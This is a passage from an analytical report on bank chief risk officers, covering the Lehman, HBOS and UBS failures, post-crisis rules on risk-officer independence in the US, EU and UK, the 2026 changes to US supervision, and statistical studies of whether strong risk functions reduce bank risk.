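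Press reports said that Lehman removed Antoncic in 2007 because she opposed its growing pile of risky assets. Valukas mentions this claim but attributes it to the press. A blog post by the training company Financial Training Partners says that her successor was the chief financial officer, who had no experience of risk management. The evidence is better in the case of Michael Gelband, the head of fixed income, who left in May 2007. Lehman said publicly that he wanted to pursue other interests, but told its staff about "philosophical differences" over growth. Gelband and Gregory both indicated that Gelband had not expanded the business aggressively enough, though Fuld disputed this. Gelband's replacement had never worked in fixed income. Gelband belonged to the first line, so a rule protecting the CRO's job would not have covered him.

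Lehman's executives acted as they did because, like many officials, they expected the trouble in subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit) to stay in that market. Expanding in earlier downturns while competitors retreated had also paid off for them. Fuld later admitted that he had underestimated both the crisis and its spread. Valukas concluded that the decisions on risk were poor in retrospect but gave no grounds for a lawsuit, since Delaware law protects business decisions unless they are reckless or irrational.

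### HBOS and Paul Moore

In September 2008, Lloyds rescued HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001 from Halifax and Bank of Scotland. International Business Times puts the bailout of HBOS at £20.5 billion. Until he lost his job in 2004, Paul Moore was the bank's head of regulatory risk, responsible for checking whether it obeyed its regulator and sold its products properly. He went public in 2009.

Moore later gave evidence to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. According to City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*, he said that people in risk and compliance faced "threatening and unpleasant" behavior and that senior executives ignored his warnings. He also objected that his concerns went to executives who were responsible for growth and might not act on a warning that got in its way.

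Van Deventer (2009), in *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure*, relied on a memo by Moore himself to conclude that HBOS was warned, ignored the warning and "shot the messenger". HBOS denied that it had dismissed Moore for raising concerns, and its auditor, KPMG, investigated and sided with the bank. Neither KPMG nor Moore was neutral, since KPMG was judging a client and Moore had lost his job. It is clear that Moore objected and left, but the reason for his dismissal remains in dispute.

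The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards published its findings on HBOS in *An accident waiting to happen* on April 5, 2013. It estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made HBOS insolvent whatever happened to its funding. According to The Irish Times' *MPs urge executive bans for HBOS failure*, the Commission held the chairman, Dennis Stevenson, and two former chief executives, James Crosby and Andy Hornby, primarily responsible. The Commission called the board "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose", as quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2013).

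According to the Herald, the bank's former leaders presented themselves to the Commission as victims of events that nobody could have foreseen. The insolvency estimate undermines this defense, because bad loans would have sunk the bank even if the funding markets had stayed open. The estimate offers only limited support for Moore's case, because his job was regulatory risk and he left almost four years before the rescue. His evidence concerns how HBOS treated the people who checked it. Showing that the bank overruled an accurate warning about its corporate loans would require evidence that someone gave such a warning.

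### UBS: the risk unit that did not object enough

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down more than $37 billion on investments linked to subprime mortgages. In April 2008 it gave its shareholders a 50-page report on the causes, which summarized a longer report to its regulator. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* attributes most of the losses to an in-house investment manager called Dillon Read Capital Management, a trading portfolio of asset-backed securities, and a desk that dealt in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools bonds or loans and pays its investors in order of rank, so the top rank loses money only after everyone below it.

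In its report, the bank partly blamed its own second line. The market risk control team had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk, even as the desk's subprime holdings grew fast, according to an AFP story in Lanka Business Online, *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008). *UBS report lists failures in risk management* recounts that the investment bank had relied on value at risk, which proved "inappropriate", and that its senior managers had not demanded risk assessments from the teams that dealt in subprime investments. As Stulz pointed out, value at risk does not show how large a rare loss could be.

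Pay had a similar effect. Swissinfo reports that UBS awarded bonuses for gross revenue without formally considering whether the earnings were sound or would last. A trader paid this way has the same incentives as the trader in Kashyap and colleagues' example who sells insurance against rare events.

UBS found no "fundamental flaw" in its objectives, but conceded that in hindsight its growth plans had contributed to the losses, as had senior managers' failure to question them enough. Several executives lost their jobs, and the chairman, Marcel Ospel, resigned in April 2008.

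### Overruled warnings and missed risks

Independence can help a risk officer who sees a danger and loses the argument, but not one who misses the danger. Lehman had both problems, sometimes in the same transaction, so it makes more sense to classify individual decisions than whole banks.

| Decision or omission | What the risk staff did | What might have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman raises its firm-wide limit to $3.3 billion | The CRO argued for a much smaller increase. | Directors who had to approve the limit and heard her case for a lower one |
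| Lehman stops enforcing its caps on single deals | The CRO objected, as did the head of the business. | A duty to tell the board, which never heard of the decision |
| Lehman commits to Archstone | They had little say. | A rule that no deal goes ahead without an estimate from the risk staff |
| Archstone is missing from the daily figures | They left it out while they looked for a better estimate. | A rough figure, entered on the first day |
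| Lehman's stress tests exclude property and private equity | They discussed the gap but did not close it. | Better judgment, or auditors who followed up |
| HBOS receives Moore's warnings | He says he warned senior executives. | A reporting line that bypassed the executives responsible for growth, if his account is right |
| The UBS desk builds up its CDO holdings | They did not challenge it enough. | Better measures of rare losses, and perhaps more independence |

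Greater independence would most clearly have helped with the problems in the first three rows, but only if someone with more power than Fuld had been willing to take Antoncic's side. Lehman's directors also wanted growth, so if she had gone straight to them in January 2007, they would have had a better debate but might well have approved the same limit.

The last row is the hardest to classify. A risk team may fail to challenge a desk because it doesn't understand the positions, or because it understands them but has learned that objecting is pointless or bad for a career. In both cases, the minutes record no objection. UBS's criticism of its risk controllers is consistent with either explanation, and greater independence would solve only the second problem.

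### Firms that cut their exposure early

In the autumn of 2007, supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States compared 11 of the largest banks and securities firms. The covering letter of the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) traces most of the losses through the end of 2007 to securities built on subprime mortgages. Some firms had deliberately kept huge holdings of the most senior tranches of CDOs without understanding the risks. Others, like Lehman, had promised leveraged loans that they could neither sell on nor cancel.

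At the firms that did better, managers looked at exposures across the firm and shared information about them more effectively. They used critical judgment when valuing complex securities, both before and after the market turned. They updated their models' assumptions as conditions changed, used several measures of the same risk, and ran better stress tests. They often linked the treasury, which manages a firm's funding, more closely with risk management.

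Most of the letter's list concerns how information moved between people who had to work together, and none of it mentions whom the CRO reported to or who could dismiss her. That emphasis fits Stulz's warning that risk managers learn less when they keep too much distance from the business. Information may also have moved well at these firms because their risk staff had enough stature to get it, which a list of practices would not show.

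Goldman Sachs is the best-known firm that acted early to reduce its mortgage risk. In December 2006, after its mortgage business had lost money for several days in a row, its chief financial officer, David Viniar, called a meeting at which executives decided to cut the firm's exposure. At about the same time, Lehman was raising its risk limit by 43 percent. Viniar was near the top of the firm and did not need to persuade a hostile chief executive. But much of this account comes from Goldman's own people, and a firm that had sold too early and missed another good year would have had no reason to publicize its decision.

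The supervisors cautioned that the turmoil was not over when they finished their analysis. In January 2008, Lehman's managers told its board that most competitors, except Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, had suffered large losses, and that Lehman should use the opportunity to grow. A ranking by losses up to that point would have made Lehman look strong, though it failed less than eight months later. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) returned to the subject after the events of 2008 had exposed further weaknesses, particularly in how firms funded themselves.

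### How far case reports can be trusted

Inquiries start with failures, so their findings need to be compared with what happened at banks that survived. Suppose executives had overruled the CRO at eight out of ten failed banks. If they had done the same at eight out of ten survivors, overruling the CRO would not help predict which banks fail. Lehman itself had expanded during the downturn of 2001 and 2002. If its risk staff objected then, no examiner went through their emails, because the bet paid off.

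Hindsight also affects what people write down. In September 2008, a Lehman risk manager, Vincent DiMassimo, wrote to O'Meara that the risk function had "lacked sufficient authority" and that the business had dominated decisions. Umezaki complained that month of a history of "end arounds" on risk decisions. Both men wrote within two weeks of the bankruptcy, when the outcome was clear. The November 2006 emails about the firm-wide limit are better evidence, because the people who wrote them didn't know who would turn out to be right.

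Most of the witnesses also had something to protect. Risk managers had reason to say that nobody had consulted them about Archstone, and Fuld had reason to describe the opposition as a squabble over profits. Directors who might face lawsuits had reason to say that more information would not have changed their decisions. UBS wrote the account of its own failure, and it may have found it easier to criticize its risk controllers than its strategy. Lehman's own records contain the raised limits and the dates of the breaches, so these are more certain than the motives.

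The scope of an investigation also limits what investigators find. Valukas was looking for grounds to sue, so he asked whether executives had been reckless or irrational. Avoiding recklessness and irrationality is a much lower standard for executives than listening properly to their risk officer. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008) reported on UBS that October but did not investigate the bank's losses from the first half of the year.

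## The rules: what regulators now require of chief risk officers

The SEC required Lehman's risk function to be independent, but that function reported to the head of a business line. After the crisis, legislators and supervisors defined independence by specifying who approves the CRO's appointment and dismissal, who sets her pay, and whom she can warn. Their rules differ between countries and even between two regulators in Washington.

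### Two sets of American rules

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, directs the Federal Reserve to require large listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks) to set up a board risk committee. The committee must include independent directors and at least one expert in managing risk at large, complex firms. The section does not mention a chief risk officer.

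The Federal Reserve added a CRO requirement in 2014 with Regulation YY. The current text, in eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, requires holding companies with at least $100 billion of assets to appoint a CRO who has managed risk at large, complex financial firms. The CRO oversees the setting of firm-wide risk limits, monitors compliance with them, and reports deficiencies and emerging risks to the risk committee at least quarterly. The CRO must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and their pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the firm's risks. The rules for smaller holding companies, which start at $50 billion, have the same wording on pay and reporting, as reprinted on CustomsMobile.

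Regulation YY would have forbidden Lehman's reporting line, but it does not specify who chooses the CRO, who can remove her, or who sets her budget. Its independence tests apply only to the chair of the risk committee, who must not have worked for the company in the previous three years or be a close relative of a recent executive.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, went further. It began pressing "heightened expectations" on large banks informally in 2010 and turned them into written guidelines in 2014 (Federal Register, 2025). The guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion of assets and make the three lines of defense a supervisory standard (full text in OCC, 2023).

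Under these heightened standards, a risk unit counts as independent only if four conditions hold. The board or its risk committee approves the framework for managing risk. The CRO has unrestricted access to the board. The board or its risk committee approves the CRO's annual pay and every decision to appoint or remove her. No first-line executive oversees a risk unit. The standards also require the CRO to rank one level below the chief executive.

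The standards also say that risk staff should inform the chief executive and the board when their view of a material risk differs from a business unit's. If it differs from the chief executive's, they should inform the board or its risk committee. They should also report significant cases in which the chief executive ignores the risk framework or lets the businesses ignore it. Lehman's board never heard that Fuld and his colleagues had stopped enforcing the caps on single deals. If the OCC's standards had applied to Lehman, its CRO would have had to report this to the board.

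### Europe, Britain and the Basel Committee

Article 76 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive (2013) requires member states to write similar protections into national law for banks of every size. The risk function must have enough authority, stature, resources and access to the board. An independent senior manager must head it, though a small bank can give the job to another senior person who has no conflict of interest. The bank cannot remove her without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. She can warn the board in that role without going through senior management. Under Article 92, her pay must not depend on the results of the businesses she oversees.

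The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, gives more detail in its guidelines on internal governance. Under the 2021 edition, banks should let the head of risk challenge decisions by management and by the board, and should record the reasons for any challenge. National supervisors must follow the guidelines or explain why they don't, and banks must make every effort to comply.

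Sir David Walker, a former banker and regulator, reviewed how British banks were governed at the government's request. His November 2009 review recommended that the CRO report to the board risk committee as well as to the chief executive or finance director, and that the bank remove her only with the board's prior agreement. British regulators made the requirement for board agreement binding when they implemented the EU directive.

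Britain's Senior Managers Regime, in force since March 2016, instead makes named people answerable. Regulators must approve a bank's CRO before she starts. One director, normally the non-executive who chairs the risk committee, is personally responsible for safeguarding the risk function's independence. The CRO must also tell regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know, so if she loses an important argument inside the bank, she may have a duty to report it to them even if her chief executive would prefer she didn't.

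The Basel Committee's 2015 principles, which bind banks only once national authorities adopt them, contain most of the same protections. Unlike the others, they also call for public disclosure when a CRO is removed.

| | Regulation YY (US) | OCC heightened standards (US) | EU directive and EBA guidelines | UK: Walker review and Senior Managers Regime | Basel Committee principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
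| Legal force | Binding | Guidelines the OCC can enforce | Directive binding through national law; EBA guidelines "every effort" | Walker advisory; regime binding | None until adopted nationally |
| Size threshold | Holding companies of $100 billion or more; similar rules from $50 billion | Banks of $50 billion or more | None; lighter duties for small banks | Walker: major banks and insurers. Regime: all banks | Large and internationally active banks |
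| Appointment | Company must appoint a CRO; no approver named | Board or risk committee approves | No approver named in Article 76 | Regulators approve the person | Board or risk committee approves |
| Removal | No rule | Board or risk committee approves | Board approves in advance | Board approves in advance | Board or risk committee approves; public disclosure |
| Reporting line | Risk committee and chief executive | One level below chief executive; no first-line superior | Able to report directly to the board | Risk committee, and chief executive or finance director | Board or risk committee |
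| Pay | Consistent with objective assessment | Board or risk committee approves | Independent of business results; remuneration committee oversees | Chair of the board or of its remuneration committee approves | Board or risk committee approves |
| Access to the board | At least quarterly reports to the committee | Unrestricted | Direct, where necessary | Direct, to the committee's chair | Direct, including without executives present |
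| Veto | None | None | None required; EBA guidelines allow one below board level | None | Only a footnote on loan committees |

### How close the rules come to a veto

No text in the table requires a bank to let its CRO stop a transaction. The EBA guidelines come closest by allowing a bank to give the head of risk a veto over decisions made below board level, such as approving a loan or a limit, if the bank also defines the veto's scope, the appeal procedure and how the board is involved.

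The CRO does have some power to make rules. Under the OCC's standards, risk staff set policies that business units must follow, including limits on concentrations of risk. In the earlier example, the corporate bond desk's estimated loss would reach $190 million against a limit of $150 million. If the CRO had set that limit, the desk could not lawfully treat her objection as a mere opinion, because exceeding the limit would break bank policy.

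But someone else can change the policy. The standards call for the bank to identify a breach, grade its severity, inform the right people, and explain in writing how it will resolve the breach. They do not prohibit the bank from doing so by raising the limit to $190 million, much as Lehman did twice in 2007. The board or its risk committee must approve significant changes to the risk framework, but an increase for a single desk may not be significant enough to need their approval.

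These texts also don't require the business to wait while the board considers a dispute. Regulation YY requires the risk committee to meet at least quarterly, or more often as needed. A desk could buy the bonds the day after one meeting, and the directors might not discuss the CRO's objection until three months later, when selling would mean a loss.

Regulators have a reason to stop there. The OCC holds business units accountable for the risks they take, but a trader who needed the CRO's consent for every purchase could blame her for the bad ones. The OCC instead gives directors the final say, and they may rely on risk reports to "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" management's decisions. This works only if the directors are willing to oppose a profitable strategy, and Lehman's directors were not.

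### Ways of sidelining a CRO that remain open

Under the rules other than Regulation YY, a chief executive who wants to remove a difficult CRO now has to persuade the board. He can still press her to resign, which the removal rules do not clearly cover, and a board that trusts him may approve a dismissal. The Basel Committee's request for public disclosure would help, because a CRO's next employer and the bank's lenders could ask what had happened, but it is the easiest provision for a bank to ignore.

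A chief executive could also keep the chief risk officer in place but deny her staff. The EU directive requires that the risk function have sufficient resources, and the Basel Committee wants the board or its risk committee to approve the function's budget. The OCC's standards are weaker. They make the risk function responsible for attracting talent and keeping enough staff, but don't give it control over its budget.

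Bank executives now have a harder time leaving the CRO out of a big deal, as Lehman's executives largely did with Archstone. The OCC's standards require banks to consider risk appetite and concentration limits when deciding on acquisitions and new products. Walker recommended that the board risk committee ensure a proper appraisal of any large acquisition before the board decides. Neither requires the CRO to approve the figures used, so executives could still rely on a figure from the business that wants the deal.

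Despite the rules on the CRO's pay, none of the provisions in the table bars her from accepting a future job on the trading desk, the inducement in Landier and colleagues' model. The OCC does address the first line's incentives, by asking banks to consider the concerns of risk staff and auditors when they set first-line pay. A desk that ignored a warning could then lose some of its bonus before any loss occurred.

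Formal protection does little to help when a CRO misjudges the risk. The standards require stress tests where appropriate, better risk data, and a yearly independent assessment of the whole framework by internal auditors or outsiders. Such an assessment might have helped UBS, but only if the auditors had understood subprime CDOs better than the risk controllers did.

### What happens when a bank breaks the rules

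Supervisors usually begin with a private finding. American examiners inspect a bank's records, interview its staff and rate its condition. If they find a serious weakness, they issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written demand that the bank correct it. The bank must keep the finding confidential. This avoids alarming depositors, but shareholders and lenders can't tell whether examiners think the CRO has been sidelined.

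An MRA can help a CRO who has lost an argument with the chief executive, because an examiner who agrees with her can put the issue before the board with a deadline. The regular contact that the Basel Committee wants between CROs and supervisors makes this more likely. According to CustomsMobile, Regulation YY requires the US chief risk officer of a large foreign bank to meet regularly with the Federal Reserve Board. The regulation's section on domestic holding companies contains no equivalent duty.

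Regulators can take stronger measures if a bank does not comply. The law behind the OCC's standards allows the agency to demand a plan for meeting them, then issue an enforceable order if the bank does not submit an acceptable plan or carry it out. American regulators can also publish cease-and-desist orders, restrict a bank's growth, impose fines of more than $2 million a day for the most serious violations, and bar individuals from banking. The EU directive provides for fines of up to 10 percent of annual turnover for a bank and €5 million for an individual.

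British regulators can fine or ban a senior manager if a breach occurred in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offense, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Personal liability gives executives a reason to listen to the CRO, since her written warning would be evidence against them. The CRO is also liable, which may encourage her to record an objection to everything, and the chief executive would then find it hard to pick out the objections that matter.

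### The 2026 rule on examiners' findings

On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, issued a final rule on findings and enforcement that narrows the grounds on which they will intervene. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the rule directs examiners to focus on material financial risks and limits how far back they can look. The rule takes effect on November 2.

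National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) describes the new test. An examiner can issue an MRA for an actual violation of banking law or regulation. Otherwise, the examiner must show that the bank departed from prudent standards and that the departure can reasonably be expected to materially harm the bank's finances or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. Lesser weaknesses become "supervisory observations", which the bank does not have to correct or show to its board.

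The definition of harm matters most for risk officers. Examiners rate American banks on six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The definition covers all of these except management, according to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026). Suppose a chief executive halves the risk staff at a bank reporting record profits. An examiner who objects now has to explain how the cut could be expected to damage one of the other five components. If she can't, she can write an observation, which the directors may never see.

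This makes the legal status of the CRO's protections more important. A bank that breaks a binding regulation commits a violation, but one that departs from the OCC's guidelines may not. On the same day, the OCC proposed a further rule about which legal violations can support an MRA, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026).

The agencies argue that examiners had spent too much time on policies and documentation and too little on the risks that ruin banks. In its 2025 proposal on heightened standards, the OCC cites 2023 congressional testimony by Jeremy Newell, who said that supervision had become "overwhelmingly focused on examining processes" rather than on banks' financial condition. This criticism is serious because examiners have limited time, and a bank can keep perfect committee minutes while holding bonds that could ruin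 it.

The rule also retains some flexibility. The riskier or more complex the bank, the less harm examiners have to show, and they can look at a single business line. The new definition does not apply to actions against individuals, because the agencies did not want the size of a banker's employer to decide whether they could punish the banker's misconduct.

Even so, the test works much better for some failures than for others. By the summer of 2007, an examiner could have argued that the $10 billion of loan commitments Lehman had made above its own caps were likely to cause losses. In late 2006, when the executives overruled Antoncic, the firm was profitable, and its weakness was that she lacked the power to stop them. Supervisors who wait until such a weakness threatens earnings will often act too late.

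Sanneh (2026) notes in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that the higher bar for formal criticism leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing downside risk. Much of that responsibility falls on the CRO, who will have less help from examiners when she raises a problem that has not yet cost anything. In late September, the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, said he was also limiting the number of days examiners can spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*).

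### The proposal to exempt most large banks

In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion of assets to $700 billion. The number of banks covered would fall from 38 to eight. Counting affiliated banks as one organization, it would fall from 31 to five. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that was highly complex or unusually risky, but it expects to do so only in "extraordinary circumstances". It also asked whether to rescind the standards.

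The proposal was not yet final in early September 2026, so the $50 billion threshold appears to remain in force. The OCC's list of its final rules for the year (OCC, 2026) includes the August rule on examiners' findings but no change to the heightened standards. The headlines of *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's digest that covers the August rule, include no such change either. The OCC has already repealed a related set of guidelines, which required large banks to plan how they would recover from severe stress. Gould says such planning distracted banks from running a sound institution (*OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

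The OCC argues that the standards are too prescriptive. They require boards to approve talent programs and assess themselves every year, which takes time from overseeing strategy and material risks. The OCC says banks freed from the standards could design a framework that suits their business and try new technology for detecting risk, while the agency could move its own staff to the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Association of Bank Directors went further and asked the OCC to rescind the standards for every bank or reissue them as nonbinding guidance, according to FindKnowDo's *Trade Groups Call for Rescission of OCC Heightened Risk Governance Standards*.

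*OCC's Bank Threshold Change Puts System at Risk, Critics Warn* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that critics called the change an overreaction. Woodstock Institute's *Comment letter* objects that size is a poor measure of complexity, since some banks with less than $700 billion in assets are more complex than their size suggests. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a May 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that 26 of the 31 largest banks would face only the risk standards that apply to community banks, and would probably take more risk for short-term profit.

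Warren's comparison with community banks is accurate for the OCC's standards but leaves out the Federal Reserve's. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* notes that the Federal Reserve's standards may still apply to many of the exempted banks. A bank whose parent has $300 billion of assets would still belong to a group with a CRO and a board risk committee. American Banker's *Warren says OCC rule limits oversight to 5 banks* reports that she also pointed to the regional banks that struggled after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, so its failure is not direct evidence about what the OCC's standards achieve.

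The OCC cites the risk committee section of Regulation YY as an example of other laws that already encourage good governance, but that section lacks the provisions that protect a CRO in a dispute. Federal rules specific to CROs would no longer require an exempted bank to get its board's approval before dismissing its CRO, or explicitly require her to tell directors when she and the chief executive disagree. These provisions cost little compared with annual self-assessments and talent programs. The OCC asked in its proposal whether parts of the standards should continue to apply to exempted banks, and these are the parts most worth keeping.

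### The Federal Reserve leans on internal audit

The August rule does not bind the Federal Reserve, which supervises holding companies, but the Fed has moved in the same direction. In November 2025 it changed its rating system for large financial institutions, which rates capital, liquidity, and governance and controls separately. A firm can now count as "well managed", and so avoid restrictions on expansion, with a deficient rating in one of the three, as long as it is not the most severe grade. The deficient rating can be the one for governance and controls, which covers the independence of the risk function.

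The same month, the Federal Reserve published a statement of operating principles for its examiners. Like the OCC, it told them to focus on material financial risks rather than procedures and documentation. It also told them to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem, if the examiners consider the audit function satisfactory.

A bank's auditors know its systems, work there all year, and have often tested the repair already, so a second round of testing by examiners can keep a finding open for months while revealing little. Relying on the auditors' testing also gives banks a reason to maintain a strong audit function.

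On the other hand, it removes a check where the three lines depend on each other. The board that trusts a dominant chief executive also oversees the head of audit, and examiners were the only people in the process whose careers did not depend on the bank. The outcome will depend largely on how carefully the Federal Reserve assesses an audit function before relying on it. Lehman's auditors raised the right concerns in early 2007, to little effect. Competent auditors can establish that a problem remains, but they need someone with authority over the bank to insist that the bank fix it.

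## Statistical studies: whether stronger risk officers mean less risk

Most of these rules rest on the belief that a bank with a stronger risk officer takes fewer dangerous risks. Inquiries into failed banks can't test this belief, so several groups of researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of American banks. Some groups found less risk or smaller losses at banks with strong risk officers, others found no clear effect, and one found that banks took on more risk after appointing a CRO.

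### Putting a number on a risk officer's strength

Ellul and Yerramilli started with the 100 largest US bank holding companies at the end of 2007 and kept the 72 with publicly traded shares, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. From annual reports and other filings, they collected six facts about each company for every year from 1994 to 2009:

- whether it had a CRO, or someone with an equivalent job covering the whole firm
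- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the person's pay, excluding stock and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for the year

The researchers combined the six measures into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation among banks. Measures that tend to rise and fall together, such as rank and pay, get large weights. This spares the researchers from deciding which measures matter most, but the weights show only which features go together, so a feature could have a large weight and do nothing to reduce risk.

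The average index rose from 0.48 in 1994 to 0.73 in 2009, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.28 across the period. Just before the crisis, Wells Fargo had the highest score in the sample, at 1.27, and JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18. Citigroup, which later needed a government rescue, scored 0.48. The lowest score was 0.14, for Corus Bankshares, whose bank failed in 2009. But Wachovia, which had to sell itself to Wells Fargo during the crisis, had an above-average score of 0.83.

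Pay was the hardest of the six to measure, because American companies have to disclose it only for their five highest-paid executives. The CRO was in that group in a fifth of the observations. For other CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay slightly below that of the fifth-highest earner. This assumption probably makes weak risk officers look stronger than they were, so it should make a link between strength and low risk harder to find.

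The CRO title spread much faster than the power that might go with it. Only 40 percent of the banks had a CRO or equivalent in 1994, but all did by 2008. The share with a CRO among the five highest-paid executives rose from 11 percent to 44 percent in 2009. In more than two-thirds of the observations, no independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in finance.

### Losses on a bank's worst days

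Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk with stock prices. For each bank and year, they averaged the stock's losses on the worst 5 percent of trading days, about 12 or 13 days. This average was 4.7 percent for the whole sample.

They then estimated an equation of this form:

tail risk this year = *a* + *b* × index last year + effects of size, capital, profits, bad loans and other bank characteristics + effect of the year

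If strong risk functions reduce tail risk, *b* should be negative. The estimate from comparing different banks was −0.009. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index would therefore have tail risk lower by 0.28 × 0.009, or about 0.0025, which is 5.4 percent of the average. Its stock would lose about 4.4 percent on a bad day instead of 4.7 percent.

They also compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the bank, such as a long tradition of caution. In this version *b* was −0.022, so an increase of one standard deviation goes with 13.2 percent lower tail risk, which means a loss of about 4.1 percent on a bad day.

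The larger figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a bank's index rarely moved that far independently of the other variables. The year, permanent differences between banks, and the other characteristics accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the index. The remaining movement was typically about 0.06, and the larger coefficient implies only about 3 percent lower tail risk for a change of that size.

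The result also depends on how the researchers adjusted for differences between banks. The raw correlation between the index and the next year's tail risk was close to zero. Large banks had higher index scores but also tended to have more tail risk, so adjusting for size is reasonable. Without that adjustment, the greater risk at large banks may have hidden a link between higher scores and lower risk.

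### Mortgage securities and the problem of size

Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with strong risk functions in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns in 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had 10.6 percent lower tail risk.

The evidence on mortgage securities is weaker. At first, banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer private-label mortgage securities, those not backed by a government-sponsored company. The coefficient was −8.5, significant at the lenient 10 percent level. When the researchers allowed for a curved relationship between bank size and holdings, it shrank to −3.4 and was no longer significant.

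The curved version is more believable. Ellul and Yerramilli measured size as the logarithm of assets, so a straight line means that every doubling of a bank's assets adds the same dollar amount of mortgage securities, whether the bank grows from $10 billion to $20 billion or from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. The largest banks held far more than a straight line would predict, and if the equation doesn't account for this, part of the difference can be mistaken for an effect of risk management.

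If strong risk officers protected their banks by blocking purchases of risky mortgage securities, those banks should have held noticeably fewer of them. The finding on bad loans remained after the same adjustment for size, so more careful lending is a more likely explanation for the main result.

The researchers also tried to separate the CRO's power, measured by relative pay, from the quality of the board committee's oversight. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with the CRO's relative pay, while fewer bad loans, better stock returns and lower tail risk were associated mainly with committee oversight. Over the longer period, only the CRO's relative pay was associated with these outcomes across banks, and neither measure was associated with them within each bank over time. A regulator could not tell from these results whether to raise the CRO's standing or improve the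 committee's oversight.

The original sample excluded investment banks, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. Ellul and Yerramilli added those two and eight other investment banks and financial firms in a separate test, and the link between the index and tail risk remained.

### Whether the risk officer made the difference

That link could still reflect the kinds of banks that choose strong risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for the hedging channel, in which riskier banks build stronger controls. Banks with less capital and larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk functions, as did banks whose chief executives stood to gain more from volatility in the bank's stock.

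Banks with long-serving chief executives had weaker risk functions. One explanation is that an entrenched chief executive can resist both a strong CRO and limits on the bank's risk. At such a bank, appointing a CRO without reducing the chief executive's power might change little.

The Russian financial crisis of 1998 provided a test of whether banks learn from large losses. Banks with above-average tail risk that year scored 0.075 lower on the index over the following decade, about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also didn't strengthen their risk functions any more than other banks. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that a fixed business model explains this better than a deliberate choice of risks and controls. So the banks with the most to learn may not hire stronger risk officers unless they are required to.

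To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers looked for something that would change a bank's index without otherwise affecting its risk. They chose the average increase in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size. Using only the part of each bank's index that this increase predicted, they again found lower tail risk at banks with higher scores, though the estimate, −0.021, was significant only at the 10 percent level.

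This method works only if the changes at similar banks affected a bank's later risk solely through that bank's own risk function. But banks of similar size tend to have similar customers and face similar supervisors. If supervisors pressed one size group harder, those banks might have both strengthened their risk functions and reduced their risks. The test also provides less information than a sample of that many banks normally would, because all the banks in a size group have nearly the same predicted change.

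A further test, which accounts for each bank's past tail risk, produced a coefficient of −0.097. Taken literally, this means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the index cuts tail risk by more than half, which is hard to believe when the first estimate was 5.4 percent. The check on this method's validity also returned a perfect score, which statisticians often treat as a warning that the check had little power to detect a problem.

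Ellul and Yerramilli say that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole link between the index and tail risk, and they think both selection and real restraint play a part. That is a fair reading of their evidence, which makes it more likely than not that strong risk functions reduce risk somewhat, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Whom the CRO reported to in the crisis

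*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied the reporting line, which the index leaves out. It compared governance data for 372 American banks as of the end of 2006 with their stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008. About one bank in eight had a CRO on its executive board, and one in twelve had a committee devoted to risk.

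Neither feature was significantly linked to returns in this sample. The executive board result fits poorly with Ellul and Yerramilli's work, since executive rank is one of the six measures in their index.

Information on reporting lines was available for only 85 of the larger banks. Their stocks lost 26 percent on average. The CRO reported directly to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six.

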